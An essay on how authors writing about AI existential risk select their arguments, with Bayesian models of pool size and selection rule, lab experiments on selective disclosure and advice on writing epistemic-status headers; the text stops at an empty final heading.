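# Disclosing how the arguments were selected in writing about AI risk

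## Why true arguments can mislead, and five conventions meant to help

Writing about AI risk mostly concerns whether advanced AI systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and how likely that is. Authors who think the risk is high and those who think it is low both have more arguments than they can print, so they choose which to include. A piece can therefore be entirely true and still mislead readers about how strong the case is. Some writers have adopted conventions for telling readers how they chose, from a one-line note at the top of an essay to publishing hostile reviews.

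Selection here means the author's choice of which available arguments or facts to show. The pool is all the arguments the author found or could have used, shown or not. LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning that has hosted much of this debate, has a glossary entry, *Filtered Evidence*, for facts that reach a reader because they support (or oppose) some hypothesis. According to the entry, such evidence can be very misleading but is still useful with care.

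### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist who has long argued that the risk from AI is high, gave the problem its best-known illustration. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, one of which holds a diamond. Some outward signs suggest a diamond but don't prove it. For example, boxes with diamonds bear a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes down the conclusion that box B holds the diamond and then looks for signs that support it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007, hosted on Read the Sequences) adds that the law forbids the arguer to state anything false but does not require him to tell everything he knows, and that the buyer cannot inspect the boxes herself.

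Suppose the arguer tells the buyer that box B has a blue stamp. The statement is true and the stamp is real evidence. But if she raises her confidence by the full weight of the stamp, and does the same for each sign he mentions next, he can bring her to believe whatever the owner is paying for, provided he has enough signs to choose from. A buyer who does this is a face-value reader, one who treats the arguments shown as if they were the whole pool. She has responded only to the stamp. In Yudkowsky's words, "The spoken sentence is not the fact itself", and she has also learned that a man working for the owner of box B chose to mention the stamp out of all the signs on both boxes.

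He uses the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, to show how much it matters how evidence is selected. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides $100,000. The host then opens the second door, revealing an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, she should switch to the third door. If he always opens the second door, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the one with the money, she should keep it. She sees the same empty room in every version, but her best choice depends on the selection rule, which is how the person showing things picks them from the pool.

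So the buyer should believe in the stamp but let it change her mind less than it otherwise would. This reduction is the discount, the amount by which a reader reduces a belief change because the author selected the arguments. Its proper size depends on the selection rule, and in simple cases readers can calculate it exactly.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns against the temptation to discount a selected argument entirely, which he expresses as "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." Every author selects, so a reader who reasons this way can dismiss any case she dislikes. She also loses information, because blue stamps are still more common on boxes with diamonds, no matter who points them out.

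The quality of the case is informative too. An arguer who can choose which signs to mention will presumably mention the strongest, so if the best he can offer is that box B is slightly lighter, the buyer can infer that he had little better to choose from. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on Gwern.net, concludes that when a reader knows someone is filtering the evidence, a weak argument for a claim can rationally lower her belief in it. For example, if the most alarming evidence in an essay arguing for high AI risk is a chatbot's rude reply, readers should become slightly less worried.

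A one-sided case is also more dangerous to readers who know less about the subject. Yudkowsky thinks that someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the dispute and her own side's best points. The opposing author's omissions hide little from her, and she should take the uncomfortable fact into account. Someone who first learns about the subject from only one side cannot guess what is missing, so she has the least information for discounting the case, even though she has the most reason to do so.

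A survey at Harvard found a roughly similar difference in how much people changed their views. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled an audience before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI threatens extinction. In a conversation of about 35 minutes after the talk, Kestin also put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

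That is what one would expect if newcomers take arguments at face value. It is also what one would expect if newcomers learned something sound that the experts had heard years ago, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. (Ten experts is a tiny group in any case, and Kestin and Soares admit as much.)

### Honest people with the same filter

The clever arguer is hired, so the buyer at least knows which side he favors. Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) considers what happens when nobody is paying and nobody lies. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 will still produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, and someone who reports only those tails can make it look as if the coin hardly ever lands heads. Readers can be very badly misled if they think the reporter is impartial, but not if they know the rule for choosing which flips to report.

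If such reporters are rare, readers can spot them by comparing their reports with everyone else's. Davis worries about a slant that many well-meaning people share. He models it with an underground society of Blues and Greens, in which a third of all facts seem to help the Blues, a third seem to help the Greens and a third help neither. In a Green city, neighbours punish anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones. They do this informally, through online pile-ons, denied promotions and lost friendships, and some join in only to avoid being punished themselves. Everyone can keep to this ratio without saying anything false.

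Davis then supposes a public decision that turns on nine facts, three of each colour. If green partisans shut out the blue facts, the public hears only six. Honest people who keep to the three-to-one limit can each mention a different blue fact, so the public hears all nine at least some of the time. Davis's measure of decision quality is higher when the public hears many facts about equally often. The ideal debate scores 3.17, the honest but careful one 3.03 and the partisan one 2.58.

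The scale on which the loss is only from 3.17 to 3.03 does not measure which side the unevenness favours. In the same model, people still mention green facts three times as often as blue ones when the true split is even, so a face-value reader, who goes by what she hears most, will come away leaning Green. A commenter on the essay was also unsure whether the scale measured the right thing. Davis himself says he may have unknowingly picked his assumptions for the conclusion they give, and he asks readers to be sceptical of them.

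His remedy is that people who cannot escape the pressure should describe it. Readers who know what an author leaves out can allow for it, which is why he writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind!" Another commenter responded by publishing his own rule: he generally avoids mainstream national politics online unless a topic bears on his charitable concerns or matters to him personally. He added that such a list goes out of date as new subjects become touchy, and that announcing that one avoids a subject is riskiest just as it becomes political, which may be when readers most need to know.

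### Why AI risk is a hard case

Shared loyalties of this sort are easy to imagine on both sides of the AI debate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss one in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They suspect that a high p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, has become a way to signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. They also think that AI researchers in general lean towards high estimates, because people enter the field believing that AI can change the world. Kestin and Soares, who mention pressures in both directions, suggest that choosing a career in AI could bias researchers towards low estimates. Both explanations of AI researchers' estimates are plausible, so an author who gives only one has selected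 which argument readers see.

In many fields, readers can compare a writer's old predictions with what happened, and so learn an economist's slant, for example. They can't do this for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check. Insurers, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record of AI takeovers. Astronomers can use physics and data from thousands of small impacts to estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact, which nobody has observed. No comparable theory links ordinary software failures to the end of humanity.

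A good record on everyday questions doesn't help much either, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

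In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that offers some evidence of how much track records help in practice. In it, 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting skill) answered questions about threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. By September 2025, when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

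But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and a participant's accuracy had no detectable relation to their view of existential risk. These results give almost no guidance to a reader who wants to trust whoever has been right lately, at least until the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, says estimates of existential risk rest heavily on theoretical arguments and expert judgement, with no standard method. A selection of arguments is harder to audit than a selection of coin flips, because nobody has a full list of the arguments. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who tell them that their company's work will destroy the world. They complain that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the AI safety community.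 They have a point, and it also applies to their own reply, because a sceptic who chooses which version of the case to answer is selecting from an unlisted pool too. A commenter accused them of selecting arguments by type, by insisting that only empirical evidence counts.

Expertise is a weaker safeguard than one might expect, because many highly qualified readers are new to these arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts P(doom) at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero, and finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

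Courts deal with selection by hearing two opposed advocates, each with a motive to raise what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks this works nearly as well as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, and much less well when it has many, as AI risk does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates the danger of accidents and misuse from the danger of systems that pursue goals against human interests. It also examines the popular objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which could be correct even if the risk of extinction were high. Someone who read one piece from each camp would not see all the arguments.

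### Five conventions

The least demanding convention is the epistemic-status header, a short note at the top of a piece on how sure the author is and how they wrote it. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a forum post about AI helping people keep false beliefs indefinitely, opens with a header labeling it as speculative fiction adapted from an earlier short post.

In a considerations-against section, an author lists reasons to doubt the piece's own conclusion. *Critiques and Counter-Arguments* (2026) is the sixth chapter of an online series, added after five in favour of work on AI safety, and its author called it a "deliberate counterweight". Some authors give the doubts a whole piece. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) outlined the standard argument and listed the holes she saw in it.

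Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing view that one can construct. Swoboda and colleagues took three objections from the popular media and rebuilt each with explicit premises and a conclusion before assessing it. One of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI.

Authors can also state their cruxes, the claims that would change their minds about the conclusion if they changed their minds about those claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament comes close to this by having participants put probabilities on dated questions, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists (superforecasters gave this 1%, domain experts 9%). These forecasts establish in advance which outcomes would be surprising, but not how much a surprise should change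 anyone's view of extinction risk.

Finally, an author can publish critics' reviews with the case, including red-team critiques, which reviewers write to find its flaws. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded a great deal of work on AI risk, does something similar by hosting Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on its website. The essay puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, so it is a standalone dissent rather than a review of a particular report.

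A clever arguer could adopt all five conventions. He could write a modest header, concede three weak objections, reconstruct an opposing view he knows how to beat, name a crux that will never come up, and invite a gentle critic. If readers then trusted him more, they would discount his arguments less when they should discount them more. An honest author who followed the conventions carefully would give readers real information about the pool of arguments and how he or she selected from it. Whether the conventions help readers discount correctly, or only signal good faith, depends on whether readers can tell these two authors apart.

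## What a reader must be told to discount correctly

A reader can work out exactly how much to discount a selected case if she knows a few facts about how the author put it together. A small model shows which facts she needs.

### Five arguments from pools of different sizes

Suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each argument about the claim favours it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. A favourable argument is therefore weak evidence for the claim, since it is one and a half times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who comes across one such argument by chance should move from 50% to 60%.

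An author who wants to persuade a reader has a pool of arguments. If at least five of them favour his view, he shows her five of those and doesn't mention the rest.

If the pool held only those five arguments, the reader has seen all of them. The probability that all five are favourable is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, if the claim is true, and 0.4⁵, or about 1.0%, if it is false. The ratio is 7.6, which raises her probability that the claim is true from 50% to 88%.

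If the author chose from a pool of ten arguments, the reader can infer from the page only that at least five of the ten were favourable. That happens 83% of the time if the claim is true and 37% of the time if it is false, so she should be 69% confident in the claim. From a pool of 20, the author can find five favourable arguments more than 99.9% of the time if the claim is true and 95% of the time if it is false. He could have written the page almost regardless of the truth, so she should be only 51% confident.

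A reader who takes the arguments at face value reaches 88% in all three cases. The correct discount is zero for the pool of five, 19 percentage points for the pool of ten and 37 for the pool of 20, but the page looks the same each time.

The selection rule matters as much as the size of the pool. Suppose the author had drawn five arguments at random and all five were favourable. The arguments he left out then had no influence on what he showed, so 88% is correct for a pool of any size. Suppose instead that he went through arguments one by one, stopped at the fifth favourable one, and showed only the favourable ones. If that took him ten arguments, he also met five unfavourable ones, which cancel the five he shows. If it took him 20, he met 15 unfavourable ones, and a reader who knew this should lower their probability to about 2%.

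| How the author chose the five arguments | Pool of 5 | Pool of 10 | Pool of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows five favourable ones whenever five exist | 88% | 69% | 51% |
| Draws five at random, and all are favourable | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Searches until he has five favourable ones | 88% | 50% | 2% |

A large pool can even strengthen a case. An author might count the arguments on each side and then write for whichever side has more. Five favourable arguments from him support 73% confidence in the claim if his pool held nine arguments and 83% if it held 21, because a majority in a large pool is less likely to be due to chance. The same five arguments from a pool of 21 support only 51% if he would have argued for the claim whichever side had more. Readers therefore learn little from the size of the pool unless they also know what he would have done if most of the arguments had gone the other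 way.

A count of the arguments for and against the claim would help the reader most, because the author can print the same five arguments whether 12 of 20 favour the claim or only eight do. If 12 favour it, eight of them cancel the eight against, and the remaining four should raise her confidence to 84%. If only eight favour it, her confidence should fall to 16%.

If the writer discloses nothing, the reader has to guess the size of the pool he chose his arguments from. Suppose she initially thinks 5, 10 and 20 are equally likely. Five favourable arguments are much easier to get from a pool of 20 than from a pool of five, so after seeing them she should put 60% on the pool of 20 and less than 3% on the pool of five. That brings her to 59% on the claim. Giving the three pool sizes equal weight would put her at 69%, which is too high because it ignores this evidence about the size of the pool.

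These calculations don't depend on tone. A modest page and a strident page with the same five arguments, chosen in the same way from the same pool, support the same belief. Tone would carry some information if modest authors tended to select less, but the clever arguer can write modestly too. It is more useful for the author to state sincerely how confident he is. If he had weighed all 20 arguments and honestly reported 84%, he would have given the reader the tally in another form. She could check a list of arguments, but to rely on his figure she would have to trust both his honesty and his judgement.

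These numbers also give a standard for judging disclosures. A disclosure tracks selection if it makes readers discount heavily selected cases more than lightly selected ones. With perfect tracking, readers would not discount the page from the pool of five at all, and would discount the page from the pool of ten by 19 points and the page from the pool of 20 by 37. Discounts of 0, 10 and 20 points would be too small but would still track selection.

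Suppose a disclosure makes readers take 20 points off every estimate. They end up at 68% each time, which is about right for the pool of ten, 20 points too low for the pool of five and 17 too high for the pool of 20. The readers have become more sceptical, but no better at telling a complete case from a cherry-picked one. A disclosure that makes every author more believable by the same amount doesn't help them tell the difference either, and it leaves readers of the most selected case further from the truth than before.

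### What *Reasoning Transparency* asks authors to state

*Reasoning Transparency* (Muehlhauser, 2017), Open Philanthropy's guide to this sort of disclosure, starts from the reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?" Muehlhauser lists what the reader would want to know to answer it, including whether the author presented the evidence fairly, how the research was done and what shortcuts were taken, how confident the author is in each claim, and what expertise, biases and conflicts of interest the author has.

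Pool size and selection rule would fit under fairness and the research process, but his three main recommendations are about the arguments on the page. He asks authors to open with a summary that links to the details, to indicate which considerations matter most, and to say how confident they are in their major claims and what support they have. An author could follow all three while showing five arguments out of 20, and the reader still wouldn't know whether to stop at 51% or 88%.

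The examples in the guide come closer to what the model requires. For one quick review, Muehlhauser reported that he had spent less than an hour, had looked only for systematic reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration (a group that reviews medical evidence) and had run a few searches for articles that challenged them. From this selection rule, a reader can tell that critics had only a small chance of being included. For a study of how philanthropists have helped build new research fields, he provided a spreadsheet of 27 cases he had considered and explained that he had mostly chosen cases that resembled the young field of AI risk research and had good sources. With the list and the criteria, a reader can look for cases he passed over and ask whether they would have changed his conclusions.

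In a report on consciousness, he also told readers that he had accepted four key assumptions before he began the research. He came away more convinced of them, which he said might be because the arguments were good or because he is as prone to confirmation bias as most people.

Full transparency takes a lot of work. The guide's extreme example is a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has 125 endnotes, and the guide recommends that most analysts not go that far. Endnotes also mainly support what an author did say. One commenter on the guide objected that covering every argument is neither practical nor necessary, and that some authors use citations to look rigorous because they expect nobody to check. Both points are fair, but disclosing how arguments were selected requires much less than covering them all. For example, "I collected about 20 arguments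 and picked the five best in favour" gives the pool size and the selection rule in one sentence.

### How far readers adjust when they know the pool

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 414 students to test whether people use that kind of information when they get it (*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, *Review of Economic Studies*).

A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn contains balls marked A, B, C or D. The red urn has 45% As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds, and the yellow urn has 10% As, 20% Bs, 25% Cs and 45% Ds. A student acting as sender sees the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and may show a limited number of them to a receiver. The receiver then states how likely it is that the urn is red. The sender earns more the higher the receiver's guess is, whatever the colour, while the receiver does best by stating what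 she believes. Senders can't fake a ball, and both players know how many balls the sender drew and how many he may show.

This setup separates two ways of misleading people with true evidence: concealment and selection. A sender who draws one ball and may show it can conceal a bad ball but can't replace it with a better one. If he draws 50 and may show one, he can select, and he has little reason to show nothing because he almost certainly has a good ball. Farina and colleagues ran six versions, in which senders could show one or three balls and drew either that same number, ten or 50. Each student played one version for 30 rounds and learned the truth after every round. The analysis covers the last 15 rounds, after students had had time to learn.

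Senders with no spare balls showed only about two-thirds of what they were allowed to show, while those with ten or 50 balls to choose from used at least 95% of their allowance. Anyone writing about AI risk has far more material than space, so selection should be a bigger worry than gaps there too, and a lack of gaps isn't evidence that the writer is being candid.

Receivers who saw a single A guessed 82% on average when the sender had drawn one ball and 64% when the sender had drawn 50. The 82% matches the textbook answer for an unselected A (0.45 divided by 0.55). With 50 balls, the correct guess would have been about 50% if all senders showed an A whenever they had one, because 50 draws from the yellow urn contain at least one A more than 99% of the time.

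But some senders were less ruthless than that, so Farina and colleagues also calculated the best possible guesses given what senders actually did. The comparison below uses equally favourable messages, with the versions in which senders had no spare balls as the baseline.

| Balls shown and drawn | Fall in receivers' guesses | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 1 of 50 | 17 points | 26 points |
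| 3 of 10 | 25 points | 31 points |
| 3 of 50 | 28 points | 43 points |

Receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary adjustment in three of the four cases and four-fifths in the other. Telling people the size of the pool did produce discounts that tracked selection, although they were too small. This is encouraging, but the students earned money for accuracy, knew the exact numbers and saw the right answer after every round. Readers of an essay on AI risk have none of these advantages, so they will probably adjust less.

 

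The average may also combine two kinds of reader. Farina and colleagues could explain the pattern by assuming that a fixed share of receivers take the balls at face value while the rest reason correctly. If so, disclosing the pool helps only people who were already suspicious.

In the version with three balls out of 50, 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow. This cost them money, and they apparently did it because they disliked deceiving people. The best possible guess from their messages had a correlation of 0.90 with the urn's colour, against 0.48 for senders who always showed their best balls. An author who makes a strong case only for what he believes follows a more informative selection rule than an advocate does. Readers who treat him as an advocate will discount him too much, but an advocate can claim to be that sort of author.

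Showing more evidence helps if the pool isn't too big. Raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible guess from 0.43 to 0.82 when senders had ten balls, but only from 0.38 to 0.39 when they had 50. Likewise, in the pool model, an author who shows ten favourable arguments from a pool of 20, instead of five, raises the correct belief in the claim from 51% to 78%, because he could find ten only 24% of the time if the claim were false. If the pool held several hundred arguments, showing ten would provide almost no evidence for the claim.

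### When selection helps the reader

All favourable arguments in the pool model are equally strong, so an author with a bad case and a large pool can match an author with a good case. Real arguments differ in strength, and a reader may learn something from how limited the best of 20 is. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows when a reader learns more from the best evidence in a pool than from the same amount of random evidence. One of its examples is an exam in which candidates choose which questions to answer.

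In the simplest version, each piece of evidence equals the truth plus random noise, and the reader knows how many pieces the author chose from. How well she can correct for the selection depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten draws lies about 1.5 above the truth on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6. She can subtract 1.5, and her estimate is then more precise than one from a random draw. With exponential noise, very high values are more common, and the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with 1 for a single draw. She can still subtract the average exaggeration, but her estimate is then less precise than one from a random draw.

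The exact condition depends on F, the probability that the noise falls below a given level. When the author shows one item, selection always helps if the logarithm of −log F is a concave function, as with the bell curve, and always harms if it is convex, as with exponential noise. Selection makes no difference under the Gumbel distribution, which is the dividing line. Roughly, selection helps when extreme values are rarer than under the Gumbel. With bell-curve noise, the reader can learn the whole truth from the selected evidence as the pool grows without limit.

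The reader also needs to know the selection rule. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when noise follows a bell curve, seeing the highest values helps the reader, but seeing only values that pass a cutoff harms her. "The strongest argument I found" therefore calls for a different discount than "an argument I thought was strong enough," even though the two sound alike.

The benefit goes to a reader who knows the size of the pool, can measure the strength of an argument on a scale, and knows how the noise behaves. Nobody knows the distribution of errors in arguments about AI takeover, so people writing about AI risk have little reason to take comfort from this. A reader who forgets to subtract the 1.5 is worse off than she would be with random evidence, and her error grows with the size of the pool.

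Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, ran a laboratory test of a related model that Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) had built to study manipulated trials. Each of two bins is equally likely to be full of red or blue balls, and a project is worth 50 points for each red bin. One player, the persuader, always wants the project to go ahead and chooses which bin to open. The other player sees only that bin and then decides whether to give up 10, 40 or 70 points for the project. In the second half of the session, the persuader secretly learned the colour of one bin before choosing. His best plan was to open that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue, and persuaders did so 84% of the time.

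If the persuader chooses a bin to open without looking and it turns out to be red, the project is worth 75 points on average, 50 for the open bin and 25 for the closed one. If he secretly looked first, it is worth only 67, because he may have avoided the closed bin after seeing what was in it. With 70 points at stake, the decision-maker should therefore always approve the project in the first case and never in the second. In practice, the approval rate fell only from 51% to 46%.

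If a blue bin was chosen blindly, the project is still worth 25 points on average. An informed persuader shows a blue bin only when both bins are blue, so seeing one means the project is worth nothing. With 10 points at stake, approval should again have fallen from 100% to zero, but it fell only from 60% to 43%.

Another group of decision-makers played against a computer that always followed the persuader's best plan, so they didn't have to wonder how a human would choose. Their approval rates fell further, from 65% to 46% in the red case and from 88% to 37% in the blue one. This suggests that knowing the selection rule for certain helps people. But each group had only 18 decision-makers, and the groups already differed before any selection took place, so the comparison is weak.

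If readers of essays behave like the participants in Degan and colleagues' experiment, an author who wants only to persuade has little reason to disclose how he selected his arguments. In theory, being able to select sometimes hurts the persuader. With 70 points at stake, a perfectly rational decision-maker refuses him even when he shows red, so he would do better if he could prove that he had chosen blindly. In the experiment, however, persuaders always gained from selection, because decision-makers corrected too little for it. Decision-makers also gained from it when they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, but lost when they leaned against.

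### Where the model breaks down

The pool model treats arguments as independent, but arguments about AI risk often aren't. For example, an argument that AI systems would resist being switched off and an argument that they would seek power may both assume that such systems will pursue long-term goals, so both would fail if that assumption were wrong.

Suppose the arguments come in groups of five that either all hold or all fail. The correct beliefs for pools of 5, 10 and 20 are then 60%, 57% and 53%, compared with 88%, 69% and 51% before. The size of the pool now makes a difference of only seven points. A reader who learns that the author has shown his whole pool of five, and therefore settles on 88%, is 28 points too confident. So an author should also say which of his arguments share a premise, and this may matter more than how many he left out.

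The arguments an author chose from are also hard to count, because people divide them differently. One author may treat competition between AI companies as a single argument, while another counts four, about secrecy, haste, cost-cutting and national rivalry. An author who wants to seem less selective can split the arguments he includes and combine those he omits, but honest authors will also disagree about the count. A rough count with a list of the arguments is more useful than an exact count without one, because readers can use the list to recount them.

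An author may also have missed arguments because of where he looked. Someone whose friends and favourite websites lean one way might come across every favourable argument but only half of the unfavourable ones. Among the arguments he finds, 75% will be favourable if the claim is true and 57% if it is false, so each favourable one is weaker evidence than it would be from an unbiased search. If he finds five arguments, all favourable, and shows them all, the correct probability for the claim is 80%, not the 88% that an unbiased search would justify. If he finds ten and shows only five favourable ones, it is 56%, not 69%. He can therefore mislead his readers, and himself, even if he truthfully says that he found ten arguments. An author who avoided critics altogether could also truthfully say that he had shown everything he found.

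An author can't list what he missed, but he can say where he looked and sometimes estimate how much he missed. In a report on treatments for insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five others that met certain criteria, including a minimum number of trials. This is a good model for disclosure where databases index the literature, but a similar estimate for arguments about AI risk would be closer to a guess.

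Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of rational agents, has raised a deeper difficulty with treating an author's choice of what to say as evidence. Doing so was easy in the pool model because the author had few options, but a real author can make any of an unlimited number of true statements. To judge why he made this one, the reader needs probabilities for all the others, including those he has yet to make, since a later remark may reveal the purpose of an earlier one.

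Demski argues that no computable procedure can always account correctly for how an author selected his arguments if the reader trusts him to be truthful, allows for the full range of things he might say and keeps her own beliefs logically consistent. Roughly, she must rule out his making any contradictory statement and leave open every consistent one, but no program can sort all statements into those two groups. Knowing him better doesn't solve the problem, because it can arise even when the possibilities she considers include a perfect model of him.

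This is a worst case, and most essays are far from it. Still, it makes more sense for the author to explain the selection, because he already knows roughly how he chose. The reader would have to reconstruct it from everything the author might have written instead.

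## Writing an epistemic-status header

An epistemic-status header can include how many arguments the author considered and the rule for choosing among them. Authors tend to use it for other things, such as how sure they are or how long they worked, which don't show readers how they picked their arguments.

### From belief tags to forum posts

The header began as a tag on personal websites. The blogger Muflax labelled posts as strongly believed, partially believed or not believed, and had separate tags for fiction and for plain records of events. Gwern, the pseudonymous owner of Gwern.net, admits in *About This Website* that he stole the idea. He kept a few of Muflax's tags but replaced the levels of belief with eight words, which run from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible". He also tags how finished each essay is and how important its topic is, so a finished essay on an important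 topic may have a main idea that Gwern thinks is unlikely.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replaced the fixed words with a free-form note. The LessWrong user quanticle, who traced this history, thought that Alexander mostly used the note as a disclaimer on very speculative posts, and that other writers then took it as permission to be witty. Quanticle was commenting on a proposal for fixed labels. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, suggested that LessWrong authors mark each post as exploratory, their best guess or authoritative, or leave the field empty, and add their own note if they liked.

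The habit also spread to the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. *Epistemic status*, an explainer posted there, uses a definition from Urban Dictionary in which the header covers the author's confidence, the reputation he would stake on the piece and the tests its thesis has passed. It also collects 13 examples. One author offers only "Divine revelation," another warns that his experience comes from only five projects, and a third reports about 40 hours of work.

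### What readers can learn from a header

A sincere probability is the most useful thing that authors commonly put in a header, because it can stand in for a count of all the arguments they know, including those they left out. Vaguer labels are poor substitutes for that count. Gwern's tag expresses either how much support an essay has or how likely its ideas are to be right, and these can be very different when the arguments have been selected. An essay may contain five good arguments for a claim while its author knows of 15 against it.

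Forty hours of work should reassure readers if the author spent them looking for mistakes. But an advocate who spends 40 hours looking for favourable arguments will find more than one who spends two, so he can be choosier about which to print. A reader who knows only that he worked hard may therefore trust him more when she should discount his arguments more.

An author who discloses a stake gives readers only indirect evidence of how he selected his arguments. *Epistemic status* suggests admitting, for example, that the main organisation discussed in the post funds the author, or that he is arguing for the importance of the field he specialised in. Readers can then suspect that he chose his arguments as an advocate would, but they still don't know how many he chose from.

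Outside review has its own selection problem. One author in the explainer's collection ran his argument by a few people, who all agreed with it, and says he is more confident than usual as a result. But an author's friends have often read the same things he has. A reviewer who reads only the draft can spot a bad argument, but will notice a missing one only if he already knows it. It would help more if the author said how he chose the reviewers and whether they raised arguments he left out.

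The explainer recommends listing biases, the main reasons for the author's belief, qualifications, effort, and feedback from others. The list doesn't include how the author found and chose the arguments, although the main reasons come close. In one sample note, an author explains that a conversation with a professional prompted the post and that arguments 3 to 6 are "more like add-ons" from later reflection. Readers learn from this which arguments he relies on, but not which ones he omitted.

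Another author in the collection admits to "highly motivated reasoning" in favour of vegetarianism and veganism. This is the closest thing to a selection rule in the list, because readers know that they are reading an advocate. They would still need to know how many arguments he chose from.

### A vague header rewritten

Suppose someone writes a post arguing that AI systems more capable than people would resist being switched off. It opens like this:

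> Epistemic status: Fairly confident, but this is a complicated topic and I may be missing something. Written over a weekend. Pushback welcome!

He seems candid, but everyone who writes about AI may be missing something. Readers learn roughly how sure he is and how long he took. A more useful version would be:

> I chose these arguments after a weekend of reading, mostly on LessWrong, including two hours looking for critics. I found 11 arguments for the claim and nine against. This post covers the five I found most convincing among those for the claim, and none of those against. Three of the five assume that such systems will pursue long-term goals. I list all 20 arguments at the end. I leaned towards the claim before I started, and I now think it is about 65% likely to be true.

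In the last section's pool model, a reader who sees five arguments that an advocate picked from 20 should be only 51% confident in the claim, compared with 88% if the reader takes the arguments at face value. Disclosing that 11 of the 20 arguments favour the claim and nine oppose it raises the 51% to 69%. An author whose pool favours his claim therefore has a reason to give the full count. The author's own estimate of 65% is slightly lower than 69%, as it should be if he allowed for the assumption that three of his arguments share.

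The note about where he searched matters too, because many people on LessWrong take AI risk seriously, so the 11-to-nine split may overstate the support for his case. He lists all 20 arguments, so a critic can point out what is missing. He could still lie about his search or pad the opposing list with weak arguments, but readers could catch him.

The probability has to refer to a specific claim. "65% confident in this post" could mean that each step is 65% likely, that the conclusion is 65% likely, or that the author is 65% sure of endorsing the post next year. An essay with several claims needs a probability for each. *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), a blog post defending headers, opens by stating high confidence about the blogger's own experience and somewhat less confidence that other people's is similar. Even without numbers, separate confidence levels are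 better than a single label for the whole piece.

It helps to keep the header short. One LessWrong user complained that a header takes up the preview that might persuade people to open a post, and he had started putting such notes after the first paragraph instead. If space is short, two sentences can cover the essentials: "I found 20 arguments, 11 for this claim and nine against, and cover my favourite five of the 11. I think the claim is 65% likely to be true." Writers can also drop the phrase "epistemic status", which puzzles newcomers. One commenter on the Forum explainer suggested "How sure I am of this" instead.

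### Unfinished ideas, excuses and jokes

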